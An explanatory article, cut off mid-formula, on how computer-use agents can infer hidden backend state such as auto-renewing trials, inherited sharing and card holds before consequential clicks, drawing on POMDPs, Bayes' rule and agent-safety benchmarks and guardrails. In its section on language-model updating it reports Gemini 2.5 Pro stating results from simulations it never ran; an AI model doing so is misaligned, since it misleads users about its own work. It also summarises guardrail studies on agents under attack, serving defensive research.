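# Inferring hidden system state from interfaces before taking consequential actions

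## What a screen shows and what the system behind it holds

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software for a user. It reads screens or tool outputs and issues clicks, keystrokes or tool calls. Much of what a click changes is in the backend, which consists of the servers, databases and automatic rules behind the interface. The backend also holds hidden state, the facts that affect what the click will do but do not appear on the current screen. Hidden state matters most before a consequential action, one whose effects on money, access, other people or data are hard or impossible to undo.

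Suppose a manager asks an agent to set up a scheduling tool for a team. The agent opens the tool in the company's shared workspace, where a colleague has saved a payment card, and reaches a page with a button labelled "Start free trial". Clicking it may also start an annual plan that renews automatically when the trial ends. It may open the team's calendar to the whole organisation, because an administrator once chose that as the default. It may also place a hold on the card, reserving a sum to test that the card works. The page shows none of these side effects, which are changes beyond the one the agent clicked for. In another workspace, the same button on the same page might only unlock some features for two weeks.

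### How an interface is put together

The gap comes from the way developers build web software. MDN's *Client-server overview*, a tutorial for people new to server programming, describes the process. When a user clicks, the browser (the client) sends the server a request. The request names a resource and a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to create something, and carries cookies, small pieces of session data that the server uses to determine who is logged in and what they may do. Code on the server looks up records in a database, inserts them into a page template, and returns the finished page with a status code.

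The page shows only part of what the system stores. The workspace's record might have forty fields, but the template for the trial page might have placeholders for only two of them, the workspace's name and logo, so the rest would stay on the server.

Servers also do work that never appears on the page. The tutorial's example is harmless, an email confirming a registration. Business systems do much more of this hidden work. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests, equipment records and expenses. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. A business rule runs immediately when a record changes, for instance to set one field from the values of others. A workflow carries out several steps and can involve other systems, and a change made by one workflow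 can trigger another.

A server may do some of the work after it responds. It may answer a request with the status code 202, which, as http.dev's *202 Accepted* explains, only acknowledges receipt. The server may have queued the request, perhaps for a batch that runs once a day, and may never fulfil it. It cannot send a second response to the same request to report the outcome. In the trial example, the agent could be looking at a confirmation page while the job that opens the calendar is still queued.

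The backend also changes between clicks. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the same web action can have different consequences depending on login, session history, delayed updates and changes made by other services. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), the interface can change while an agent is still computing its next move, so a click that suited the screenshot is out of date before it lands.

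### What screenshots, page structure and tool replies leave out

The agent's observation is what it receives at one step, usually a screenshot, a description of the page's structure, a tool's reply, or some mixture of these.

A screenshot shows only part of a program's state. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that displays the same total whether it contains a formula or a typed number. Rows may also be hidden or off-screen. Because many states can produce the same pixels, better vision cannot in general recover the state from a screenshot, though further steps sometimes can. For example, selecting the cell reveals the formula. The paper proposes an agent that reads files and application data directly through code. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, this design raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed from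 20.6% to 26.9%.

The same experiments show a limit to that remedy. A version that could use only code averaged 45.9% in partial credit, below the 54.8% that the same model averaged from screenshots alone. Yang and colleagues also note that not every application exposes its state to code. The scheduling tool's billing table, for example, sits on the vendor's servers, where a customer's agent would normally have no right to query it.

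Page structure usually means either the DOM, which is the browser's full tree of page elements, or the accessibility tree, a condensed version made for screen readers. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that the condensed tree is appealing because it strips out decorative markup and keeps roles, labels, focus and interactive elements. But the tree can mishandle overlapping elements, so that an agent clicks something in the background while a dialog is open.

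Many of the labels are also missing. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks that developers use to train and test agents. About 43% of the elements that needed a text description had none. For input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers), the figure was about 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a name. An unlabelled switch might control who can see a calendar. The 43% figure is probably somewhat too high, because some unlabelled images are decorative and need no description. The data also come from Android apps, so the percentages may not carry over to web pages.

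Agents can combine the DOM with screenshots. According to Dong and colleagues, the DOM carries meaning that pixels may obscure, while screenshots keep visual relationships that accessibility trees lack. Using both gives a better account of the page, but it cannot reveal a record that the server never sent to the browser.

Tool replies can also omit changes to the system, even though they come from the backend itself. In the ServiceNow environment, an ordinary reply contains a success message, an error code or the record the agent requested, but not the changes that workflows make afterward. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, deliberately includes a similar gap. A hidden variable determines whether a particular operation took effect, and the agent sees only what the tools return.

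### A model for acting on partial information

The standard mathematical model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the present state came about. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, who brought the model into AI from operations research, define it by six parts in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998).

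| Part | Definition | In the trial example |
|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | The possible conditions of the world | Plan type, trial already used or not, calendar default, card on file, page now open |
| Actions, *A* | What the agent can do | Click the button, open the billing settings, ask the manager, stop |
| Transition function, *T(s, a, s′)* | The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* | The chance that the click starts an annual plan, given the workspace's settings |
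| Reward, *R(s, a)* | The expected immediate gain from taking *a* in *s* | The worth of a working scheduler, minus unwanted charges and exposure |
| Observations, *Ω* | What the agent can receive | Screenshots, page structure, tool replies |
| Observation function, *O(s′, a, o)* | The probability of receiving *o* after *a* has led to *s′* | The chance of seeing "Trial started", which may be the same with or without a hold on the card |

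The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the model to computer use in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of methods that train agents by trial and error. Their hidden state includes application memory, files, databases and network state. They treat transitions as partly random because of network delays and asynchronous updates. They report that the usual reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. If "finished" means only that the trial is running, a setup that also published the calendar earns the same reward as one without that side effect.

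In the model, every action both changes the world to some degree and returns some information, so there is no separate category for looking. Kaelbling and colleagues count this as one of the model's strengths. Opening the billing settings changes little and may reveal a lot. Clicking "Start free trial" is also informative, since the card statement will later show what the button did, but the user may have been charged by then. Choosing between such actions involves weighing the value of information, which is roughly how much better the later decision should be for having looked.

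Because the agent cannot see the state, it needs a belief, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible hidden states based on everything it has observed and done. Kaelbling and colleagues reject the simpler policy of acting on the latest screen alone because it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. They illustrate how a belief helps with a robot in a corridor of four squares, where one square is the goal and the other three look identical. If the robot moves east twice and never sees the goal, it should conclude that it is probably at the eastern end, even though its view has not changed.

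The trial page works in the same way. If the agent saw "annual" selected in the billing settings six steps earlier, that is relevant to the click, but the trial page looks the same whether or not "annual" is selected. Researchers call this state aliasing, and *The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 800 pairs of such cases collected from real Android applications.

A single best guess about the state is also not enough, because it discards the degree of doubt. An agent that is 55% sure the calendar will stay private has the same best guess as one that is 99% sure, but the two should act differently. A properly computed belief keeps that doubt and makes the full record of past steps unnecessary, because the record contains no further information about the present state. Agents built on language models mostly work from a history of past screens and actions, or a summary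 of it, and any estimate of the hidden state stays implicit. That history can also be incomplete. If the administrator changed the calendar default last week and the agent has never opened the page that displays it, the history contains no evidence of the change.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a complete and correct model of how the world works and what counts as reward, and is uncertain only about the present state. This assumption is too strong for the scheduling tool, and it helps to distinguish three things the agent may not know.

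A screen may not show the system's present state, such as whether a workspace has already used its trial or whose card is on file. These facts are in records that somebody with the right access could look up.

An agent may not know the rules that determine what its actions do. Even if it could read every record in the workspace, it would still not know that the vendor turns an expired trial into an annual plan. In some of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the agent receives audit logs that list every change to the database, with the table, column, old value and new value. The agent can then see what its last action triggered, but it can't see the workflow that made the changes, so the effects of its next action remain uncertain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, regard this as normal for an agent that deals with outside systems. Documentation goes out of date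 and software changes, so in their view an agent should treat what it thinks it knows as hypotheses, and try small exploratory actions before consequential ones. They base this argument on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and do not test it by experiment.

The distinction between a hidden record and an unknown rule is partly a modelling choice, since a modeller can include the rule in the state as another hidden variable. In practice, they differ in how an agent learns them and how long that knowledge stays accurate. An agent can check a record by looking at the billing page, but the record may change by the next day. Learning a rule takes documentation or several observed cases, after which the agent can apply it in other workspaces until the vendor changes it.

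The user's wishes may be unclear. The manager might be glad or appalled to pay for a year, and the agent has to ask because no billing page shows which. This is a separate problem from inferring hidden system state, which concerns the records and the rules, but the user's wishes do affect which hidden facts are worth finding.

### Saved or unsaved: Desktop-Delta Bench

Hidden state is not peculiar to remote servers. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, divide the state of an ordinary desktop computer into five parts:

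- the visible interface;
- hidden application state, such as which window has focus, what is on the clipboard and which edits are unsaved;
- persistent state, meaning files, saved documents and attachments;
- runtime state, for example whether a program is running or has frozen;
- task context, including the user's corrections and any safety constraints.

A screenshot is a rendering of the system's state, and quite different states can look almost the same. A saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. The screen can also change when nothing important in the system has, as when a cursor blinks.

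Their benchmark tests whether models can follow changes in such a system. People carried out office tasks on Linux machines while software recorded the screen and every input. In each of 463 test items, a model receives three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in order. In 105 of these items, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording. The model is not told whether a decoy is present, so blind guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. The researchers tested eight models in July 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, correctly answering 65.1% of the items without a decoy and 65.7% of those with one. With the task instruction in view, Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the decoy 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right in only 51.4% of cases, so it ordered the remaining two screenshots little better than chance.

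One group of 106 items comes from recordings about hidden state, such as saving and reopening a document or waiting for a background conversion to finish. The best score on this group was 62.7%, close to the same model's 63.8% over all items, so these recordings were not unusually hard. Adding the task instruction raised the best score to 67.5%. It improved all eight models' scores on this group but lowered five models' scores over the whole set. This fits the idea that context helps when the picture is ambiguous, though some models gained less than two points.

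Another 1,550 items show the screen just before and after a single action, and the model has to identify the action. Models recognised clicks well, but they identified the exact key command, such as the shortcut for saving, at most 46.4% of the time.

These scores are weaker evidence about how well models infer hidden state than they may appear. Human reviewers discarded 1,182 of the 2,732 candidate before-and-after pairs as ambiguous, keeping only those where the two images were enough to determine the answer. The benchmark therefore measures how well models read visible changes, and the discarded pairs suggest how often a screen does not show even which action produced it. The browser tasks also ran on local pages with no network or live accounts, so no item involves anything like the vendor's billing table.

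## Listing what a click may change out of sight

An agent can only estimate hidden facts it has thought to ask about. If it doesn't think of the calendar when it reaches the "Start free trial" button, it won't ask who can read that calendar, however carefully it reasons about the price. An agent preparing for a consequential click therefore starts by listing what the click could change.

### Six questions for one control

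The agent applies the procedure only to the control that commits the user, such as "Submit", because filling in a form usually changes nothing lasting until somebody presses it. The agent first states the effect it wants, in this case a working scheduler for the team. For each of six questions, it then notes the possible side effects and the backend fact that determines whether they occur.

| Question | Possible side effect of "Start free trial" | Hidden fact that decides it |
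|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and when? | The vendor charges a colleague's card for a full year when the trial ends | Plan attached to the trial, number of members, card on file |
| Who gains sight of what? | The whole organisation can read the team's calendar | Default visibility of new calendars |
| Who receives a notification? | Every member of the workspace gets an invitation by email | Whether the tool invites members automatically |
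| What renews or expires? | The plan renews every year, and the workspace uses up its only free trial | Renewal terms, earlier trials |
| Which automatic rules fire? | The company's finance system opens a purchase request | Rules set up by administrators, some of which may trigger others |
| How long can someone undo it? | Cancelling costs nothing until the trial ends, and then only stops the next year's charge | Cancellation terms, who has the right to cancel |

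The agent can cross out a row once evidence settles it. For instance, if the workspace has no stored card, the agent can cross out the charge to a colleague. The remaining rows are the hidden facts it has to estimate or check.

These questions suit account and billing pages. An agent working with files should also ask what the action would overwrite or delete, and whether the target is correct. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a safety benchmark for desktop agents, includes both risks in its definition of an unsafe action, along with exposing information, weakening security and creating an outside commitment.

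### Subscriptions

A free trial that turns into a paid plan is a subscription with a delayed first payment. The click that starts the trial creates a record on the vendor's servers with a plan, a price, a payment method and an end date two weeks away. On that date, a scheduled job charges the card unless somebody has cancelled.

When a page asks for a card number, the person filling it in can tell that money may be involved. That warning is missing in the shared workspace because the vendor already has the number. If the plan costs 20 per member per month, billed annually, and the workspace has twelve members, the charge is 2,880, though the trial page may show only the 20.

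The cancellation terms determine how much of this someone can still reverse. Some vendors require notice before the last day of the trial, and only some refund unused months. If the vendor lets only administrators change billing, an agent using an ordinary member's account might be able to start the trial but not end it.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million consumers. The FTC had alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership programme, without their consent and knowingly made it hard to cancel. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither Amazon nor the two executives included in the settlement admitted guilt. Amazon maintained that it works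 to make joining and cancelling simple.

The remedies in the case are its most useful part for an agent making such a list. During enrolment, Amazon must now disclose the cost, the date and frequency of charges, whether the subscription renews automatically, and how to cancel. Those disclosures cover the list's questions about payment and renewal, and part of its question about undoing. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer use one reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which mentioned only shipping although it declined a paid membership. The order applies only to Amazon, so an agent should not assume that another vendor's trial will lapse just because the page states no terms.

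### Shared visibility

Items often inherit permissions from the folder or workspace that contains them. A document created in a shared folder is usually open to everyone who can open the folder, and a new calendar may inherit the workspace's access list. Because nobody grants these people access one by one, whoever creates the item may not think of them. Moving an existing file into a shared folder can also give more people access to it.

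Link sharing gives access to anyone who has the link. The owner cannot list the readers in advance, because any recipient can forward the link, and a search engine may find it if someone posts it on a public page.

A publication default is a setting someone chose earlier for all new items, such as the administrator's choice for new calendars in the trial example.

To work out who gains access to an item, the agent has to combine the people named on it, those who inherit access and anyone who may obtain a link. A sharing panel that lists only the named people will make the audience look smaller than it is.

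In the summer of 2025, people's ChatGPT conversations began to appear in Google results. The users had created links to share the conversations and ticked an option that let search engines find them. OpenAI withdrew the option soon afterwards. People seem to have thought of a link as something for a friend or colleague and agreed to publication without taking in what it meant, even though the option was labelled.

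Restricting access later does not make readers forget what they have read. For this reason, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) places deliberately sending content to outsiders at the least reversible of its five levels, even when the sender can delete the message.

### Payment holds

A hold reserves money without moving it. The seller asks the bank that issued the card for authorisation, and if the bank agrees, it sets the sum aside. The seller can then release the hold or capture the payment, which means collecting all or part of the sum. An authorisation that the seller never captures eventually lapses. Hotels and petrol stations use holds because they do not know the final bill in advance.

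Suppose the account behind the colleague's card contains 200, and the trial places a hold of 150.

| Event | Balance | On hold | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the click | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The bank authorises 150 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| The colleague tries to pay 100 elsewhere | 200 | 150 | 50, so the payment fails |
| If the seller releases the hold | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| If the seller captures the full 150 instead | 50 | 0 | 50 |

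The colleague's payment fails although the account still contains 200 and the vendor has collected nothing. The harm appears in a different transaction, and the colleague may not know that the scheduling tool caused it. On a credit card, a hold reduces the available credit in the same way.

Cancelling the trial may not free the money immediately, because the seller has to release the hold and the bank has to process the release. The hold's effect depends on its size and the funds available. A hold of 1 would rarely cause trouble, but the agent normally cannot see the colleague's balance.

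### How long an effect stays reversible

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025), in *From Interaction to Impact*, classified the consequences of actions in phone apps. They drafted a taxonomy and refined it in four one-hour workshops with 12 experts from a large technology company. The final version has ten general categories, divided into 35 specific ones. The general categories are:

- the user's intent;
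- the impact on the interface;
- the impact on the user;
- the impact on other users;
- whether and how someone can reverse the action;
- what remains after a reversal;
- what happens if someone repeats the action;
- whether the effect depends on the current state or on outside conditions;
- whether the user can verify that the action took effect;
- when the impact occurs and how long it lasts.

The draft had only three grades of reversibility: immediate, in several steps, or impossible without outside help. The workshops added time limits and stages. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards. Reversal can also leave traces, such as a confirmation email. In the trial example, the manager may be able to avoid the charge by cancelling during the first two weeks, but would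 have to ask for a refund after that. Neither step would recall the invitations already sent to colleagues.

The workshops also added the categories for other users and for dependence on state. The example for dependence on state is a bank login that triggers extra checks because the customer is abroad.

To test models against the taxonomy, the researchers asked 15 people to record actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent. The participants used remote iOS devices with 97 available apps, most of which had test accounts, and produced 250 recordings. Annotators excluded 41 as incomplete and rated 73.2% of the remaining 209 as having at least moderate impact, meaning that users would want to confirm the action or do it themselves. In samples from two existing collections of phone tasks, the figures were 7.8% for AndroidControl and 1.9% for MoTIF. Training an agent only on those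 collections would therefore expose it to few consequential actions.

The model results are now mainly of historical interest. A version of GPT-4 that could read images did best, with 58.4% accuracy in judging overall impact as minimal, moderate or significant. That was with the taxonomy, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning; without them, it scored 25.8%. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. Models also overestimated some risks, as when GPT-4 gave the highest rating to clearing a calculator's empty history.

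People found reversibility hard to judge too. The first two annotators agreed on it only 55.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for overall impact, perhaps partly because a recording of a few screens often does not show how to undo the action. We can also learn little from the study about hidden effects. Zhang and colleagues excluded passive consequences such as changed recommendations, and did not test models on verification or duration, because most of the recorded actions had immediate and visible results.

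According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is acting can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. The team's calendar could fail all three conditions if the agent did not note the old setting, only an administrator can change it back, and an outside guest of the workspace has already opened the calendar.

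An undo button also needs a list of side effects, because it can erase other people's work. In the experiments with files and databases, restoring a saved copy of a file brings back the original contents but also erases anything a colleague has written since. Deleting a database table that the agent created can destroy a row that someone else added to it, while leaving the database looking just as it did before the agent acted.

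### Risk labels and hidden state

Going through six questions at every click would be slow, so developers may prefer to attach a risk label to each action in advance. The largest test of this idea for web pages is Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, a dataset of 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Trained annotators gave each action one of three labels:

- SAFE, for trivial effects that change no stored state, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it;
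- LOW, for minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart;
- HIGH, for significant or irreversible effects, or effects that may touch other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risk, such as sending an email or deleting an account.

These tiers describe consequences, while Zhang and colleagues' three levels describe how much control users would want to keep. The two can differ. For example, someone might be happy to let an agent send a routine email that WebGuard would label HIGH.

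Without special training, the models of 2025 did poorly. GPT-4o had the best average accuracy, at 57.5%. OpenAI's o3, a model built for longer reasoning, recognised between 26% and 51% of HIGH actions, depending on the group of websites and the form of input. Training on part of the dataset raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from about 38% to 80%, and the share of HIGH actions it caught from about 20% to 76%. On social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had kept out of its training, it caught 66.8%. Zheng and colleagues consider this too low for real use and point out that even a guardrail that catches 95% of risky actions misses one in twenty.

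One of the errors they describe involves a "Checkout" button. The model labelled it HIGH, apparently because of its wording, although clicking it did not necessarily place an order. Better knowledge of that website would fix this. "Start free trial" is harder because of state aliasing, where workspaces in different states show the same page. Suppose HIGH is the correct label in a share *p* of these workspaces. A guardrail whose only input is the page must give them all the same label, so it will be wrong in at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* of them. If *p* is 0.3, labelling the button HIGH gives a false alarm in 70% of workspaces, and any lower label is too low in the other 30%.

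This limit may account for some of the errors on WebGuard. When annotators were unsure about an action, they could perform it and revise the label based on the result. A label could therefore depend on details of the annotator's account that were missing from the model's input, such as whether it had a stored card. Nobody has measured how often this matters.

Waghmare and Sufi found an example of a fixed label failing. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, and rated the commit command in Git, a system programmers use to track versions of files, as fully reversible. The documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases, but it did not restore everything when the user was partway through merging two versions.

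Their study also shows how much labels can vary with the labeller. Tool developers can attach standard hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it. When the researchers converted these hints to their own scale, 118 of 481 tools got a different label from the draft. One of the two researchers then reviewed a sample of 148 tools with an AI model's help and gave the same label as the draft to only 75. When the reviewer's label differed, it was usually a less reversible rating, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it.

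A label can depend on more than the control itself. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's guard treats any tool that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the guard to recordings of agents under attack. In all 29 runs where the attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the guard would have requested approval. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes, would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web page requests as a possible leak, and every recording came from the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

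OSGuard tests whether models detect that a familiar task has become risky. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 desktop tasks from the original OSWorld and made 45 new versions by changing files, settings or other parts of the environment. They kept the instructions the same and left each task with a safe solution. Without a guardrail, an agent completed 28 of the 45 safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail checking each action, unsafe completions fell only to 15, and safe ones stayed at 28. The same guardrail had reached 79.9% accuracy on a separate set of 324 actions, though it did markedly worse on those from the altered tasks. The annotators had labelled these actions using the same information the guardrail received, so facts missing from the screen cannot explain the drop.

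A label on a button is therefore best used as a prompt to go through the list. A label such as "HIGH if the workspace has a stored card and the plan renews automatically" could be correct in every workspace, but the agent would still have to check whether those conditions hold.

### Pages designed to conceal costs

The gaps described so far come from ordinary software design, but some companies also hide costs on purpose. Dark patterns are interfaces that steer people against their own interests. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) cites an influential description by Mathur and colleagues, which lists five characteristics of dark patterns: asymmetric, covert, deceptive, information-hiding and restrictive.

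*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, 100 of them from real websites. In most of the tests, the patterns worked on agents around 70% of the time, compared with about 31% for people. The gap was smaller for "sneaking", which includes fees added late and preselected extras. Sneaking worked on 50% to 86% of attempts by agents and 54.5% of attempts by people. It caught people more often than any other pattern, so a human glance at the checkout page is a weak safeguard.

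*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five agents by adding unrequested items, such as a donation, to their carts or raising the total to 120% of the correct amount. With only a general warning that websites may be untrustworthy, all five went ahead every time they reached the altered page. When given explicit rules to check for extra items and compare the total with the sum of its parts, they went ahead with unwanted items in 11% to 27% of cases, but with a wrong total in 75% to 100%.

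All the figures needed to spot the wrong total were on the page, and the agents had been told exactly what to compare, but they mostly still went ahead. This is discouraging for any checklist delivered as written instructions. Larger errors were easier to notice. GPT-5.1 missed every total inflated to 1.2 times the correct amount but caught many more at 1.5 or 2 times.

More recent models do better at some of this. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces that steer buyers without showing any false facts, using methods such as sponsored placement, preselected extras and prices that rise later in the purchase. Agents from five model families bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of attempts without steering and 17.3% with it. When late price increases were the only steering method, GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model, chose the wrong product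 in 35 of 60 attempts, each time the one whose full price appeared late.

Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning generally made agents more susceptible, but Li and colleagues later found the reverse. With all the steering methods active in their general store, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and different generations of models, but the newer result is probably a better guide to current systems. Even with extensive reasoning, though, GPT-5.6 Sol made no correct purchase in 50 attempts in a catalogue of 2,112 products, although it succeeded 90% of the time when the steering was off.

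A separate checker can also screen each click. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained one to judge from a screenshot whether a click would land on a deceptive element, and report that it cut such clicks by 53.8%. It looks for traps visible on the page, so it would have no basis for blocking a click on a trial button that looks honest but signs the user up for an annual plan.

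Li and colleagues had more success by making verification a separate step. Their system records the user's request before the agent starts browsing. It also gives the agent a tool it can call before buying to check whether missing or conflicting facts could still change its choice. In the general store, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's correct purchases from 11.7% to 66.7%. Putting similar guidance in the prompt raised them only to 30.0%, even though the agent took nearly as many extra steps.

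## Working out the present hidden state from the screen and the history

After listing the hidden facts, the agent has to judge how likely each one is. One is whether the free trial turns into a paid plan. The agent can't see the renewal terms, but what the page shows and leaves out is evidence about them.

### Updating a belief with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E*:

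P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

P(*H*) is the prior, the agent's belief in the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the agent starts with a prior of 0.6 that the trial renews. It reads the trial page and finds no renewal notice. If 30% of renewing trials lack a visible notice, and 95% of non-renewing ones do, the belief falls to

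0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.56 ≈ 0.32.

The agent then learns from the vendor's help pages that the trial requires a payment card. If 95% of renewing trials require one, and 20% of the others do, the agent takes 0.32 as its new prior and gets

0.95 × 0.32 / (0.95 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

Only the ratio between the two likelihoods matters. The missing notice counts against renewal by about 3.2 to 1, and the card requirement counts in favour by 4.75 to 1. Together they favour renewal by 1.5 to 1, so the agent's estimate ends up close to where it began. If the agent had stopped after reading the trial page, it would have thought renewal unlikely.

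Updating on one piece of evidence at a time like this assumes that the pieces are independent given the hypothesis. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states this assumption alongside the rule, but agents can easily violate it. If an agent sees the card requirement again on the checkout form and counts it as fresh evidence, its belief rises from 0.69 to 0.91, although it has learned nothing new.

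### Where the likelihoods come from

The best source for these numbers would be a count, such as how many of the last thousand renewing trials showed a notice. An agent will rarely have one, but it may have documentation, records from other workspaces, or a language model's general impression of how software companies behave. The figures above are invented for illustration, and an agent's own estimates may have little more evidence behind them.

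These numbers can be wrong because they describe the wrong group of vendors. The 0.3 might suit vendors in general but not those that use dark patterns. If 80% of renewing trials from those vendors lack a notice, the same two pieces of evidence lead to a belief of 0.86.

An agent can also misdescribe its evidence, for example by recording "no notice on the page" when it has seen only part of the page. Suppose it saw only the top half, and any notice is equally likely to be in either half. The chance of seeing no notice is then 0.65 if the trial renews and 0.975 if it doesn't, so the agent's belief that the trial renews should fall only to 0.5. If the agent used the figures for the whole page instead, it would put the chance of renewal much too low.

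The rule can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so an agent that starts out certain that the trial does not renew will stay certain whatever it reads later.

### Allowing for change

The trial's terms stay the same while the agent reads about them, so Bayes' rule alone was enough. Other hidden facts change, either because the agent acts or because somebody else does. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out the general update in two steps. The agent first predicts, using the transition function to work out how the state may have moved since the last update:

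b̄(*s′*) = Σₛ *T*(*s, a, s′*) × *b*(*s*)

It then corrects the prediction with the new observation, multiplying each b̄(*s′*) by the probability of that observation in state *s′* and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the agent looked at the calendar settings last Monday and was 95% sure that new calendars were private by default. In a typical week, there is a 10% chance that an administrator switches a private default to public, and a 5% chance of the opposite switch. By this Monday, the agent's confidence that new calendars are private should have fallen to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 86%, even though it has seen nothing new.

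Leaving out the first step gives a wrong answer whenever the state can change. This mistake is easy to make, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm made it.

### Whether language models update correctly

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so that models could not rely on remembered facts. Each model received the prior, the exact probabilities linking protein classes to test results, and up to six results, and then gave the probability of each of eight classes. Without written reasoning, all five models gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, by the last result than an exact calculator that chose its own tests. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer.

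A harder version had no simple formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference calculation.

When models were asked about related events in separate chats, their answers often contradicted one another, for instance by giving probabilities that could not all be correct. Within a single chat, the share of contradictory cases fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A computer-use agent that starts a fresh model call at every step could therefore infer a different state each time, even if the workspace hasn't changed.

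Chattopadhayay and Halder propose having a separate program calculate and keep the belief about the hidden state. The language model chooses actions using only the resulting probabilities, without seeing the raw history, because it might otherwise act differently on two histories that justify the same belief but differ in wording or order. In two simulated tasks, agents with this program earned more and decided more consistently than agents that reasoned from the history. Filbry and colleagues think reasoning models may no longer need such strict control, but they still recommend writing the belief down so that it stays consistent between conversations and people can inspect it.

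In both sets of experiments, the researchers gave the model the rules of its world or let their own program use them. But no vendor publishes the probability that its trial page omits a renewal notice. For the scheduling tool, current models can probably do the arithmetic, but the numbers that go into it are doubtful.

### Identical screens with different outcomes

With state aliasing, the screen contains no evidence that separates two possibilities. To define it exactly, let *h* and *h′* be two histories that end on the same screen, and let P(*y* | *h*, *a*) be the probability of outcome *y* if the agent takes action *a* after history *h*. The two histories are aliased when

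O(*h*) = O(*h′*), but P(· | *h*, *a*) ≠ P(· | *h′*, *a*) for at least one action *a*,

where O(*h*) is the screen at the end of *h*.

In their study of Android apps, Liu and colleagues define the outcome as the next screen, which is too narrow for some consequential actions. Two workspaces may both show "Trial started" after the click, but only one may be charged two weeks later. These workspaces need not count as aliased under the next-screen definition. For the agent, the outcome should include the records behind the screen.

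A predictor given only the current screen and the proposed action must treat both cases alike, just like a guardrail given only the page. We can measure the resulting error with log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Suppose the two histories are equally likely and each leads with certainty to a different outcome. The best possible prediction is 50% for each, which gives a loss of −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit every time. A predictor that was also given the history would have zero loss. Predicting 99% for one outcome and 1% for the other is worse, with an average loss of about 3.3 bits.

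The general result is similar. Let P_A and P_B be the true outcome distributions, π_A and π_B the shares of the two histories, and *M* = π_A P_A + π_B P_B their weighted average. For any shared prediction *q*, the extra loss compared with knowing the history is

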